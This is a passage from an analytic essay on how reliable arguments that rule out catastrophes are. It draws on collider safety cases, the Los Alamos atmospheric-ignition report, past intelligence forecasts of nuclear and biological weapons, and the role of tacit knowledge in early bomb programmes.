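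Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an American machine that opened in 2000, needed about 30 steps to show that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the upper limit the analysis gave for the annual risk.

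These rates are only rough guides to P(not A). Some retractions are for fraud, and many errors don't affect a paper's conclusion. For example, a rounding error might change a risk of one in a billion to two in a billion. The relevant probability is the chance of an error big enough to invalidate the argument, which could be lower than the retraction rate or, in a new field, much higher.

To make P(A) easier to estimate, Ord and colleagues split it into three probabilities and multiply them: that the background theory is adequate, that the model built from it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His arithmetic was correct, so rechecking it would not have revealed his mistake: nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because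 of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to collide protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, such collisions could make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed that radiation, and critics asked what would happen if a black hole survived and began to swallow the Earth.

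CERN's main answer was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have already produced collisions as energetic as the LHC's without causing a catastrophe. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have struck the Earth with at least the LHC's collision energy since the planet formed. About 100,000 complete LHC programmes would produce that many collisions. The Sun, which has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has had as many as about a billion programmes would produce.

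Ellis and colleagues acknowledged a gap in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made by two beams meeting head-on could be slow enough to stay. The Earth's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after RHIC began running on the basis of a safety report that had overlooked it. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

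Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, set out to close the gap about speed. They gave the reasons to expect black holes to decay, then assumed that all those reasons were wrong. Most stable black holes would carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped any charged ones that cosmic rays made, with no visible ill effects. So they also assumed that the black holes somehow lost their charge. What would happen next depends on the distance below which extra dimensions affect gravity. If it is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, very dense old stars that astronomers can still see.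 These ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls into at least one of them. Wherever Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they assumed the worst, which meant the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in a star.

Ord and colleagues admired this layered approach but did not think it settled the matter. The destruction of the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths (the probability of disaster times the number it would kill), then the probability that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it was, would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. They allowed, generously in their view, that the argument might have only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The probability of disaster given a flawed argument would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought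 it overly bold to assume so without a further argument. The LHC went ahead and has done no harm, but this doesn't show who was right, because that outcome was overwhelmingly likely even at the risks that worried them.

### If the argument is wrong, is the catastrophe likely?

P(X|not A) is the number most open to challenge here. A flawed proof that a machine is safe is not evidence that the machine is dangerous, as a reader pointed out in the comments on Schneier's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009).

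Someone who calculates that a lottery ticket has one chance in 100 million of winning may have made a mistake, but the mistake doesn't give the ticket one chance in 1,000. A commenter on the 2010 essay *Advancing Certainty* stated the rule that people whose calculation is wrong should go back to what they believed before they did it. The essay makes a stronger claim, that people need a reason to doubt a calculation. "Science has been wrong before" is a poor reason if scientists have since found out why and stopped making that mistake.

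In a related argument, the philosopher David Thorstad says in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism, that most strong claims about the far future must have minute probabilities, because there are countless such claims and they can't all be true. In his view, anyone who gives such a claim a 1 per cent chance has to argue for it. Richard Chappell, another philosopher, replied that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that neither side may treat its own starting point as the default.

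This objection is largely right about the LHC. For a black hole to destroy the Earth, gravity would have to be unexpectedly strong at short distances, and the black hole would have to be stable, lose its charge and grow quickly. Ellis and colleagues knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole was both stable and neutral. Critics also found two real gaps in the cosmic-ray argument, and both times the repaired argument still showed no danger. So a value of P(X|not A) below 0.15 per cent was easier to defend than Ord and colleagues allowed.

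If a calculation that rules out a catastrophe is wrong, it is much harder to argue that the catastrophe is still unlikely when it involves a weapon. Nobody at CERN was trying to make a black hole that would destroy the Earth, but people who want a weapon look for any method that works. Once the calculation ruling out their weapon fails, making it is an ordinary engineering problem that somebody is working on, and the chance of success might be 10 per cent. Rutherford's case against atomic energy failed in this way because it covered proton beams but not neutrons.

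Ord and colleagues also considered whether their argument might prove too much, because no one can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. They answered that, with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. In their version of the worked example, both unknowns are one in 1,000, which raises the estimated risk from one in a billion to one in a million. They accepted that their own paper might be flawed, but someone who is 90 per cent sure that it is should still put the risk at about one in 10 million.

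A second argument for the same conclusion reduces P(not A) if it could still hold when the first fails. Three independent arguments, each with a one in 100 chance of being flawed, have only a one in a million chance of all being flawed. A one in 1,000 chance of a mistake common to all three would raise that to about one in 1,000. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, warned that the evidence from the Moon and stars was not independent of the theoretical case for the safety of the RHIC collider, because physicists needed theory to interpret that evidence.

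### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to make nuclei in the air fuse, starting a reaction that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, was among those who considered and dismissed this concern, as Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts. The fullest surviving analysis is Los Alamos report LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first test.

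Fusing nitrogen would release energy, but hot air radiates energy away, so the reaction can spread only if it releases more energy than the air loses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that the nuclei reacted about as readily as their size would allow, that every reaction was one of the most energetic kind, and that the energy stayed where it was released. They also considered the other ingredients of air, the hydrogen in steam, and the products of the nitrogen reactions, and argued that none of these would add much.

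The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. Just above 100 billion degrees, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. According to the report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs much bigger than any then under consideration could produce such a temperature. The factor of 1.6 leaves out another kind of energy loss that would become important in a very large fireball.

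LA-602 gives no probability of disaster. Its conclusion leaves open the possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommends more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Yet in 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had been prepared to stop the test if the chance of catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any calculation had produced this number. He asked Bethe, who thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. A physicist could have reached such a figure by estimating the chance of an error in the analysis, but there is no sign that anybody did.

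Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, returned to the problem in 1979 and also asked what would have to be different for the Earth to burn. They found that the oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite them. This is more reassuring than a factor of 1.6 because it shows how far actual conditions are from dangerous ones.

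### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb designed at Los Alamos. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

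The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had assumed that only one would add much to the explosion, but the other reacted as well. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, because the physicists understood the theory but had left out a reaction that mattered. They chose the example because it comes from a hard science and the physicists knew that a mistake would be serious.

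Castle Bravo's yield was more than twice the prediction. An error of that size in LA-602 would have been enough to eliminate a safety factor of 1.6. However, the Castle Bravo prediction was a best estimate, which is as likely to be too low as too high. LA-602 deliberately overstated the danger at every step, so it could absorb some mistakes. Overstating the reactions on a list doesn't protect against a reaction missing from it, which is why LA-602 also needed its survey of the other nuclei in the air.

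### Who checks the argument

A strong argument from theory therefore uses bounds that err towards overstating the danger, and is backed by at least one other argument that doesn't rely on the same assumptions. It also needs reviewers who want to find it wrong, and the collider reports were weakest on this point. Mangano co-wrote both the black hole paper and the official safety review that relied on it, and four of the review's five authors worked at CERN. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then described the review as "proof" that the machine was safe. It also notes that CERN's previous safety report, from 2003, had relied on black holes evaporating.

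Kent, an outsider, found mistakes in the RHIC papers. One group of physicists had calculated that the risk of the collider destroying the Earth during its ten-year life was below two in 100 million, and concluded that it was safe to run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that a risk at that limit, repeated over 500 million years, would probably destroy the planet. Over ten years, it would mean 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He stressed that the figure was an upper limit and that the true risk could well be zero. A second group had described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after he objected.

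As a remedy, Kent proposed in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that one team make the case for safety and another try to refute it. Ord and colleagues recommend the same, with the teams taking several turns, and think such methods could often make errors many times rarer.

### Why claims about skill rarely qualify

Most claims that a weapon is too hard to make rely on the group's lack of training or tacit knowledge. Such claims are hard to bound conservatively. Konopinski and his colleagues could assume that nitrogen nuclei reacted as readily as their size allowed and still find that the air would not burn. The equivalent assumption about attackers is that they are gifted, patient and lucky, and the obstacle then usually disappears, because no known law sets a minimum time for learning a laboratory technique.

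Independent arguments are also scarce. An expert may cite past groups' failures, the difficulty of the techniques and colleagues' opinions, but the colleagues often base their opinions on the same failures. No one has observed 10²² attempts to make the weapon. Unlike nitrogen, people can also change their methods when something goes wrong or hire someone who knows more.

Hostile review is harder for claims about weapons than for the LHC's safety case. A critic of the LHC could publish every flaw in that case without making the collider more dangerous. But the best way to refute a claim that amateurs couldn't make some weapon would be to explain how they could, and responsible critics will keep that to themselves. A weak claim may therefore go unchallenged in public for years.

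Suppose an expert puts the chance that a certain group could make a weapon at one in a million, but arguments like the expert's are wrong one time in 20, and the group would have a 10 per cent chance if this one is wrong. The overall chance is then about one in 200, and the expert's estimate has almost no effect on it. In the $100 billion example, a chance of one in 200 is enough to justify the precautions.

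Some claims about what people can do are more reliable because they rest partly on physics. No group, however skilled, can make a nuclear explosive without fissile material, and physicists can calculate roughly how much it would need. Whether the group could buy, steal or produce that much is still a question about people, but it is narrower than the question of whether the group could make a weapon.

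## Past estimates checked against what happened

We can seldom work out from physics alone what a group of people can do, so governments ask experts to judge. Many of those judgements are now old enough to check, and some of the best-known ones seriously overestimated or underestimated what the group could do.

### Weapons that came sooner than expected

In July 1948 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, told President Truman that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. His *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date. The CIA couldn't tell how far the Soviet project had got, so it filled the gaps from American, British and Canadian experience. It had also heard that in the summer of 1947 the Soviet leadership was worried about slow progress.

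The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and five days later an American weather plane picked up radioactive traces over the North Pacific. Burr (2009) recounts from declassified documents that a CIA paper issued on 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. That same day, the science adviser Vannevar Bush and several colleagues wrote to the head of the Air Force about the evidence that the test had already happened. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

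The Soviet bomb came almost four years before the CIA's most probable date and about ten months before its earliest possible one, so the range was wrong as well as the best guess. Soviet secrecy was exceptionally tight, but Burr also blames the analysts, who treated the bomb as a marginal part of their work on Soviet intentions. They ignored what the CIA's own agents had learned about a factory in Soviet-occupied Germany that supplied a material for uranium production. They also didn't know how much Soviet spies had taken from the Manhattan Project. The stolen information saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

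Hillenkoetter told Congress that the error was only "a few months", counting from the forecast's earlier date of mid-1950. The committee chairman then read out the later date, mid-1953. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), issued that October, also mentions only mid-1950. Because the forecast contained two dates, the CIA could afterwards choose the one that made its error look smaller.

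American analysts did better with China at first. In April 1962, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962) said that China's first nuclear test would probably come after 1963, perhaps by several years. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) then reported that new photographs showed China had begun a bigger programme than analysts had believed likely. In August 1964 they judged that China probably wouldn't test a bomb before the end of the year, but it did so on 16 October.

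*Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a CIA memorandum from the day before the test, set out the reasoning behind the August estimate. The analysts could see that the test site might be ready by about October. But the only plutonium plant they knew of was still under construction in September 1963 and couldn't have produced enough plutonium for a bomb until about mid-1965. China's bomb used uranium-235, which the analysts had been sure China couldn't yet produce at weapons grade. They had repeated Rutherford's mistake with proton beams by working out how long one route would take and applying the answer to all of them. They had also discounted good evidence from the test site because it didn't fit that timeline.

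In November 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. Their reason was that they had detected no formal, coordinated programme. After the 1991 war they learned that Iraq had been pursuing many ways of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report on intelligence failures, recounts this history. Iraq still had no nuclear weapon in the late 1990s, so the forecast was literally correct, but nobody knows when Iraq would have succeeded without the war and the years of inspections that followed.

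The Soviet biological programme was a still larger surprise. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. American officials suspected a violation after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they badly underestimated the scale of the work until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described it. They had misjudged a programme that already existed, rather than made a wrong forecast. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites estimates that the Soviet Union spent $35 billion on biological weapons, fifty times as much as the United States.

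### Weapons that were not there

In October 2002 the American agencies made the opposite mistake about Iraq. Most of them judged, with "moderate confidence", that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. They also believed that it had biological weapons, mobile factories for making more, and probably a chemical weapons stockpile, possibly as large as 500 tonnes. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led team searched the country and concluded that Iraq had not tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991. The team found no biological stockpile, no mobile factories and no substantial chemical stockpile.

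The main evidence for a nuclear programme was that Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which could have been used in centrifuges to enrich uranium. But the tubes were the same size and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and they were probably meant for rockets. Nearly everything the agencies thought they knew about the mobile factories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

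*Case Study* accepts that the analysts had reason to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before. It faults them for letting that suspicion grow until they "shifted the burden of proof, requiring evidence that Iraq did not have WMD" (weapons of mass destruction). When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, they took this as a cover story. After learning in 1991 that they had missed one hidden programme, they also overcorrected, and read the lack of evidence for another as a sign that Iraq was hiding it.

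### Attacks that did not happen

In late 2004 and early 2005 Senator Richard Lugar, who had long worked to secure former Soviet weapons, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts and received 85 replies. On average they gave a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The averages were 33 per cent for a major biological attack by terrorists, 31 per cent for a chemical one, and 40 per cent for an attack affecting much of a city with a dirty bomb, an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, put the combined risk over ten years at as high as 70 per cent.

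None of these attacks had happened when Booker, Baxter and Scouras checked for *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024). The experts also overestimated how many new states would get nuclear weapons. Their median forecast was four within ten years, and only eight of the 77 who answered expected fewer than two. The only state that could count is North Korea, which held its first nuclear test in 2006. Bunn (2018), in *For Security's Sake*, counted nine nuclear-armed states, the same number as thirty years earlier.

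Lugar had warned that his survey wasn't a scientific poll. He and his staff chose the experts, and he wanted to draw attention to the spread of weapons. Almost four-fifths of the respondents thought their countries were spending too little to prevent it, and none thought they were spending too much. Booker and colleagues nevertheless found that most of the 119 documents citing the survey did so uncritically. They also found unusually many answers between 50 and 59 per cent, probably because many experts had written 50. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and such answers would have raised the averages.

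Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, published the best-known forecast of nuclear terrorism in 2004. He wrote that terrorists would more likely than not explode a nuclear bomb somewhere within ten years unless governments did much more to prevent it. He bet $51 against his colleagues' $49 that this would happen by the end of 2014, and lost.

The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, set up by the US Congress, made a similar forecast in *World at Risk* (2008). Its members thought terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, unless the world acted decisively and urgently. They expected a biological weapon sooner than a nuclear one. They and their staff had interviewed more than 250 officials and experts over six months, and they cited the growing number of groups aligned with al-Qaeda and poor security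 at laboratories. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, the forecast drew more attention and criticism than the report's fifteen recommendations.

The commission didn't say how large an attack had to be for its forecast to come true. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi mailed letters containing ricin, a plant poison that counts as a biological weapon under American law, to President Obama and a senator. Nobody died, and the commission clearly had something more serious in mind, but someone defending the forecast could argue, at a stretch, that it was correct.

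### How wrong the forecasters were

A forecast of 29 per cent isn't refuted when the event doesn't happen, because it also implies a 71 per cent chance of no event. The table includes a later forecast by Allison, from 2018, and compares each forecast with that of an imaginary sceptic who gave every attack a 1 per cent chance. The last column gives the factor by which the lack of an attack should shift the odds in the sceptic's favour.

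| Forecast | Probability of an attack | Chance of no attack if the forecast was right | Factor favouring the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, nuclear, ten years | 29% | 71% | 1.4 |
| Lugar survey, dirty bomb, ten years | 40% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Lugar survey, any of the four types, ten years | 70% | 30% | 3.3 |
| Allison, nuclear, 2004 to 2014 | 51% | 49% | 2.0 |
| 2008 commission, any type, to the end of 2013 | just over 50% | just under 50% | 2.0 |
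| Allison, nuclear, to the end of 2024 | 51% | 49% | 2.0 |

Someone who thought Allison and the sceptic equally credible in 2004 should have favoured the sceptic by two to one in 2015 and by about four to one in 2025. This weakens Allison's credibility, but not decisively. Multiplying all six factors together would be a mistake, because the forecasts cover overlapping years and share forecasters. Allison, for example, answered Lugar's survey and sat on the 2008 commission.

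Booker and colleagues judged the experts' predictions poor, partly because so few experts had answered zero. That is too harsh, since an event that didn't happen may still have had a real chance of happening. Their own illustrative calculation combines the survey with what has happened since, and it lowers the average estimated chance of a nuclear attack within ten years only from 29 to 23 per cent.

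Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, defended his 2004 estimate in the same way. If a coin is said to land heads 51 per cent of the time, a single tail is very weak evidence against that figure, and he thought it would take a lifetime of decades without an attack to prove him wrong. His statistics are sound but don't help his case much. If one decade without an attack can hardly count against the 51 per cent figure, the figure must have come from something other than the record, and readers need to know what that was.

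He then put the chance of an attack before the end of 2024 at 51 per cent or higher, and called this the second flip of the coin. He was writing as of the end of 2017, when three years of that decade had already passed without an attack, so a 51 per cent chance implies an annual risk of nearly 10 per cent over the remaining seven years, up from about 7 per cent in his original forecast. Yet he credited governments with thousands of actions that had made an attack harder. He also listed developments that raised the risk, such as North Korea's growing arsenal and the end of American and Russian cooperation on nuclear security. He gave no calculation weighing the two lists, and said the number came from his gut.

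Allison also wrote that it didn't much matter whether the chance was 51 or 15 per cent, because the consequences would be so bad and the remedies were cheap. He is right about whether to take precautions, since both figures are far above the probability at which a loss that large would justify them. But because both figures lead to the same policy, we can't use the policy's success or failure to judge whether the forecast was good.

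### Whether the warnings prevented the attacks

Allison thinks governments may have changed the odds, partly because people like him raised the alarm. By his count, more than a dozen countries gave up all their weapons-usable nuclear material, and more than 50 civilian research reactors shut down or switched to fuel that is much harder to turn into a bomb. His forecast and the commission's both applied only if governments failed to act.

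The foiled plots that Allison names, such as those of the "underwear bomber" on a Christmas Day flight and the Times Square bomber, involved ordinary explosives, which is some evidence that nuclear plots were rare to begin with. Prevention would be a good explanation for the lack of nuclear attacks if the police had repeatedly arrested people who were close to completing a nuclear bomb. The evidence isn't conclusive, because when a government removes uranium before anyone tries to steal it, there is no foiled plot to count.

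A conditional forecast can still be fair if the forecaster says in advance what would meet the condition. The commission could have listed the actions that would count as decisive and given separate probabilities with and without them. An attack would have vindicated the commission, but its forecast as written could also be defended if no attack came, on the grounds that the world had heeded the warning.

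Even if prevention played no part, the quiet years are weak evidence that these weapons are too hard to make. An attack requires somebody to want a weapon, try to get it, succeed, and then use it. Righetti reports that the most common explanation for the absence of terrorist epidemics is technical difficulty, which also partly explains why people have rarely tried. Allison thought that most terrorists had lacked technical and organisational skills, and warned that the situation could change overnight if they acquired them. Both explanations fit the record, and a count of attacks can't distinguish between them. The terrorism forecasters may also have judged terrorists' capability correctly but overestimated how many would try.

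In 2002, the intelligence agencies were wrong mainly about what Iraq was doing. In the 1990s they had estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb once it restarted work. Iraq never restarted, so nobody found out whether that estimate was right.

### What a search that finds nothing can show

Like a null result from a study, a report that "we found no sign of it" carries more weight the more likely the search was to find the weapon. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a country has a secret programme, and a search then finds nothing. If the search had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a programme, the probability that one exists falls to 9 per cent. If it had a 20 per cent chance, the probability falls only to 44 per cent.

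In 1990 the agencies saw no sign of a coordinated Iraqi programme, so they expected no bomb for years, without allowing enough for Iraq's skill at hiding such a programme. They were more careful in October 1997. They had "no firm evidence" that Iraq had restarted its programme, but six years had passed since the war, and they said they couldn't be certain whether the five to seven years had already begun.

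The same arithmetic shows that the reasoning of 2002 was wrong. Skilful concealment lowers the chance of detection, which makes a failed search less informative. In the example, as the chance of detection drops from 90 per cent to zero, the probability of a programme after a failed search rises from 9 per cent to 50 per cent, the analyst's starting estimate, and can go no higher. An analyst who becomes more suspicious because a search found nothing has therefore made an error, however well the other side hides things.

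A search that is good at finding one thing may also be useless for finding another. The filters on the American weather planes could catch debris from a nuclear explosion, so clean filters in the summer of 1949 were fair evidence that nobody had recently tested a bomb in the atmosphere, but they gave no information about how close anyone was to building one. All 111 alarms the system raised before the Soviet test had natural causes such as earthquakes. The Air Force could tolerate so many false alarms because checking one took little more than another flight and an analysis of the samples.

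The chance of detecting a weapons programme is hard to know. One way to estimate it is to take the programmes that everybody now accepts existed and count how many intelligence agencies found at the time. They found Libya's nuclear programme but missed much of Iraq's before 1991. This count leaves out programmes that nobody has ever discovered, so it overstates the chance of detection. Biological work is especially hard to find because it uses the same equipment as ordinary research. The 2008 commission said the treaty against biological weapons had suffered serious violations that "went undetected for years". A few people in a private laboratory would give an intelligence agency even less to notice than a Soviet institute did.

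### Why famous errors are a biased sample

People remember these cases because they were embarrassing or contributed to a war, so they are not a random sample. Suppose an agency makes 100 estimates and gets 90 right. If historians write about eight of the ten errors and only two of the 90 successes, 80% of its famous estimates will be wrong, compared with 10% of all its estimates.

Intelligence successes are easy to find, though some, such as the 1962 estimate on China, are little known. Time's *No Holds Barred* briefly mentions that the inquiry that called the intelligence on Iraq "dead wrong" also praised the discovery of Libya's nuclear programme. Even the 2002 estimate on Iraq was right that the country had missiles that exceeded the range the United Nations allowed. In *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, Burr (2014) found that analysts at the State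 Department and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had judged the dangers of a Chinese bomb more accurately early on than a more alarmed office in the Pentagon.

Published forecasts of terrorism are also skewed toward warnings, because most reassuring forecasts are never published. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looks back about 25 years to the attacks by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. It describes how senior figures then predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years, and calls Allison and Lugar the most notorious of them. An official who privately expected no such attack would have been right, but would have had little reason to publish that view.

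A fairer test would use every estimate an office made on a subject, including the dull ones. Even then, counting each estimate separately would overstate the evidence. In 1948, and twice more in 1949, the CIA gave mid-1953 as its estimate for the first Soviet bomb. These estimates repeated one judgement that nobody had revised, so they should count as one error.

### Whether to correct in one direction

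All four underestimates concern governments, and three of the four overestimates concern terrorism, so experts may tend to underestimate states and overestimate terrorists. One reason for caution about treating the two alike is that states can spend far more. Righetti cites an estimate that al-Qaeda's annual income was about $30 million, less than a thousandth of what the Soviet Union spent on its biological weapons programme in total.

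The comparison is unfair, however, because the forecasters were predicting different things. Analysts who studied states estimated whether a government had a weapon or when it would get one, while those who studied terrorists predicted whether anyone would carry out an attack. Experts who predicted a nuclear attack by a state would also have been wrong, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. To support a claim that terrorists can't make a weapon, someone would need to check past forecasts of which weapons small groups could make if they tried, and nobody has done this.

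Iraq is the best argument against a general correction. After 1991 the agencies corrected for having underestimated a secret programme by presuming that Iraq was guilty, which helped produce the error of 2002 and did not improve their search. They had been wrong in 1990 because they put too much weight on a search that was likely to miss a hidden programme. They would have done better to identify that cause, improve the search and state plainly how much it could have missed.

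The record supports wider ranges. The Soviet test fell outside the CIA's range, and the Chinese bomb used a material the analysts had almost ruled out. An estimate based on one known route to a weapon should allow for a route nobody has noticed, which makes early dates more likely than calculated. When the evidence is a single informant, or a purchase with an innocent explanation, the estimate should allow for there being no programme at all.

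Checking past forecasts cannot calibrate the very small probabilities on which some decisions depend. Righetti notes that forecasts of rare events gain little from comparison with the past. For example, if one forecaster gives an attack a 1 per cent chance per decade and another gives it 0.1 per cent, a decade without an attack shifts the odds in favour of the second forecaster by less than 1 per cent. A century without one would shift them by a factor of only 1.1.

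## What nuclear weapons programmes show about difficulty

States that tried to build nuclear weapons left much better records than terrorist groups have, so their histories are the best evidence of what holds such a project back. Every state had to obtain fissile material and turn it into a bomb. Disagreement about how hard nuclear weapons are to make is mostly about how much difficulty the second task adds.

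### The case that skill is a barrier

The best-known argument that the second task is hard is in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995). They asked whether someone with the right documents could build a bomb, or would also need tacit knowledge. Their evidence came from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, later programmes, and interviews with nearly fifty current and former weapons laboratory staff.

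In 1942 physicists expected Los Alamos to be small. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, wrote that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought making a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000 (MacKenzie, *Knowing Machines*, 1996).

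The basic idea of the bomb was already known by April 1943, when new recruits at Los Alamos heard it explained in a course of lectures. Most of the remaining work was practical. The staff had to purify and shape unfamiliar metals, invent instruments, and make parts to a precision that no army had ever needed. They hired an entomologist and other biologists for their experience in handling tiny samples. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the specks they had studied before, so they had to abandon one of their planned bombs, and Oppenheimer nearly resigned.

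This proves that the physicists underestimated the job, but not that it required tacit knowledge. Engineers and metallurgists might have brought written knowledge that the physicists hadn't read. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the history suggested that the job did require tacit knowledge, but admitted that the historians they relied on had not investigated this question.

In interviews, American designers said that they still relied on judgement, although by the late 1980s they had computer programs of up to a million lines. One had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and failed, because the knowledge was "too dynamic". A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and one interviewee thought the country had only about fifty good designers.

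Many of the interviewees who said that designing nuclear weapons depends on judgement also opposed a ban on nuclear tests. This gave them a motive, since the more a weapon depends on judgement, the stronger the case for testing it. But the minority who favoured a ban also thought judgement mattered, and so did the laboratories' computing specialists, who had the most reason to say that computer programs were enough. A bigger problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons, designed so close to the limits of what would function that small changes could make them fail. Cruder and heavier weapons are less sensitive to such changes, and a new nuclear state or a terrorist group would try to build those first.

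### Trying to copy a bomb

If documents were enough to build a bomb, a country with a good description of a working one should have been able to copy it quickly. The table uses MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A stolen description of an American bomb |
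| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Very little |

The Soviet description of the American bomb came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow. Stalin gave the project the highest priority, and its designers set out to make a copy, yet they took slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people, and an official asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

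Britain had the people as well as the information, including Fuchs, whose spying had not yet been discovered. The Los Alamos veterans wrote a manual from memory, hoping to spare their colleagues the work of repeating the American experiments, but their colleagues still had to do that work. The veterans knew what the finished parts looked like but often not how to make them. A 1944 plan had given Britain's entire atomic research establishment fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the weapons work alone employed more than 1,000. Pakistan later had similar trouble. According to American officials, China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked, but the Pakistanis still needed several years to master part of it.

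The same histories contain some evidence against this argument. The first tests of the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India all seem to have succeeded, although the Soviet, French and Chinese designers had never worked alongside anyone who had already designed a successful bomb. If the necessary skill could pass only from person to person, some of these tests should have failed. The designers evidently acquired it by trial and error. Livermore, a new American laboratory with access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, did fail in its first two tests in 1953, one of which left the tower that had held the bomb standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so its failures are weak evidence about copying.

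The times in the table are also hard to interpret, because each country was producing fissile material as well as designing a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore declined to estimate how long the design alone takes.

### Can anyone uninvent the bomb?

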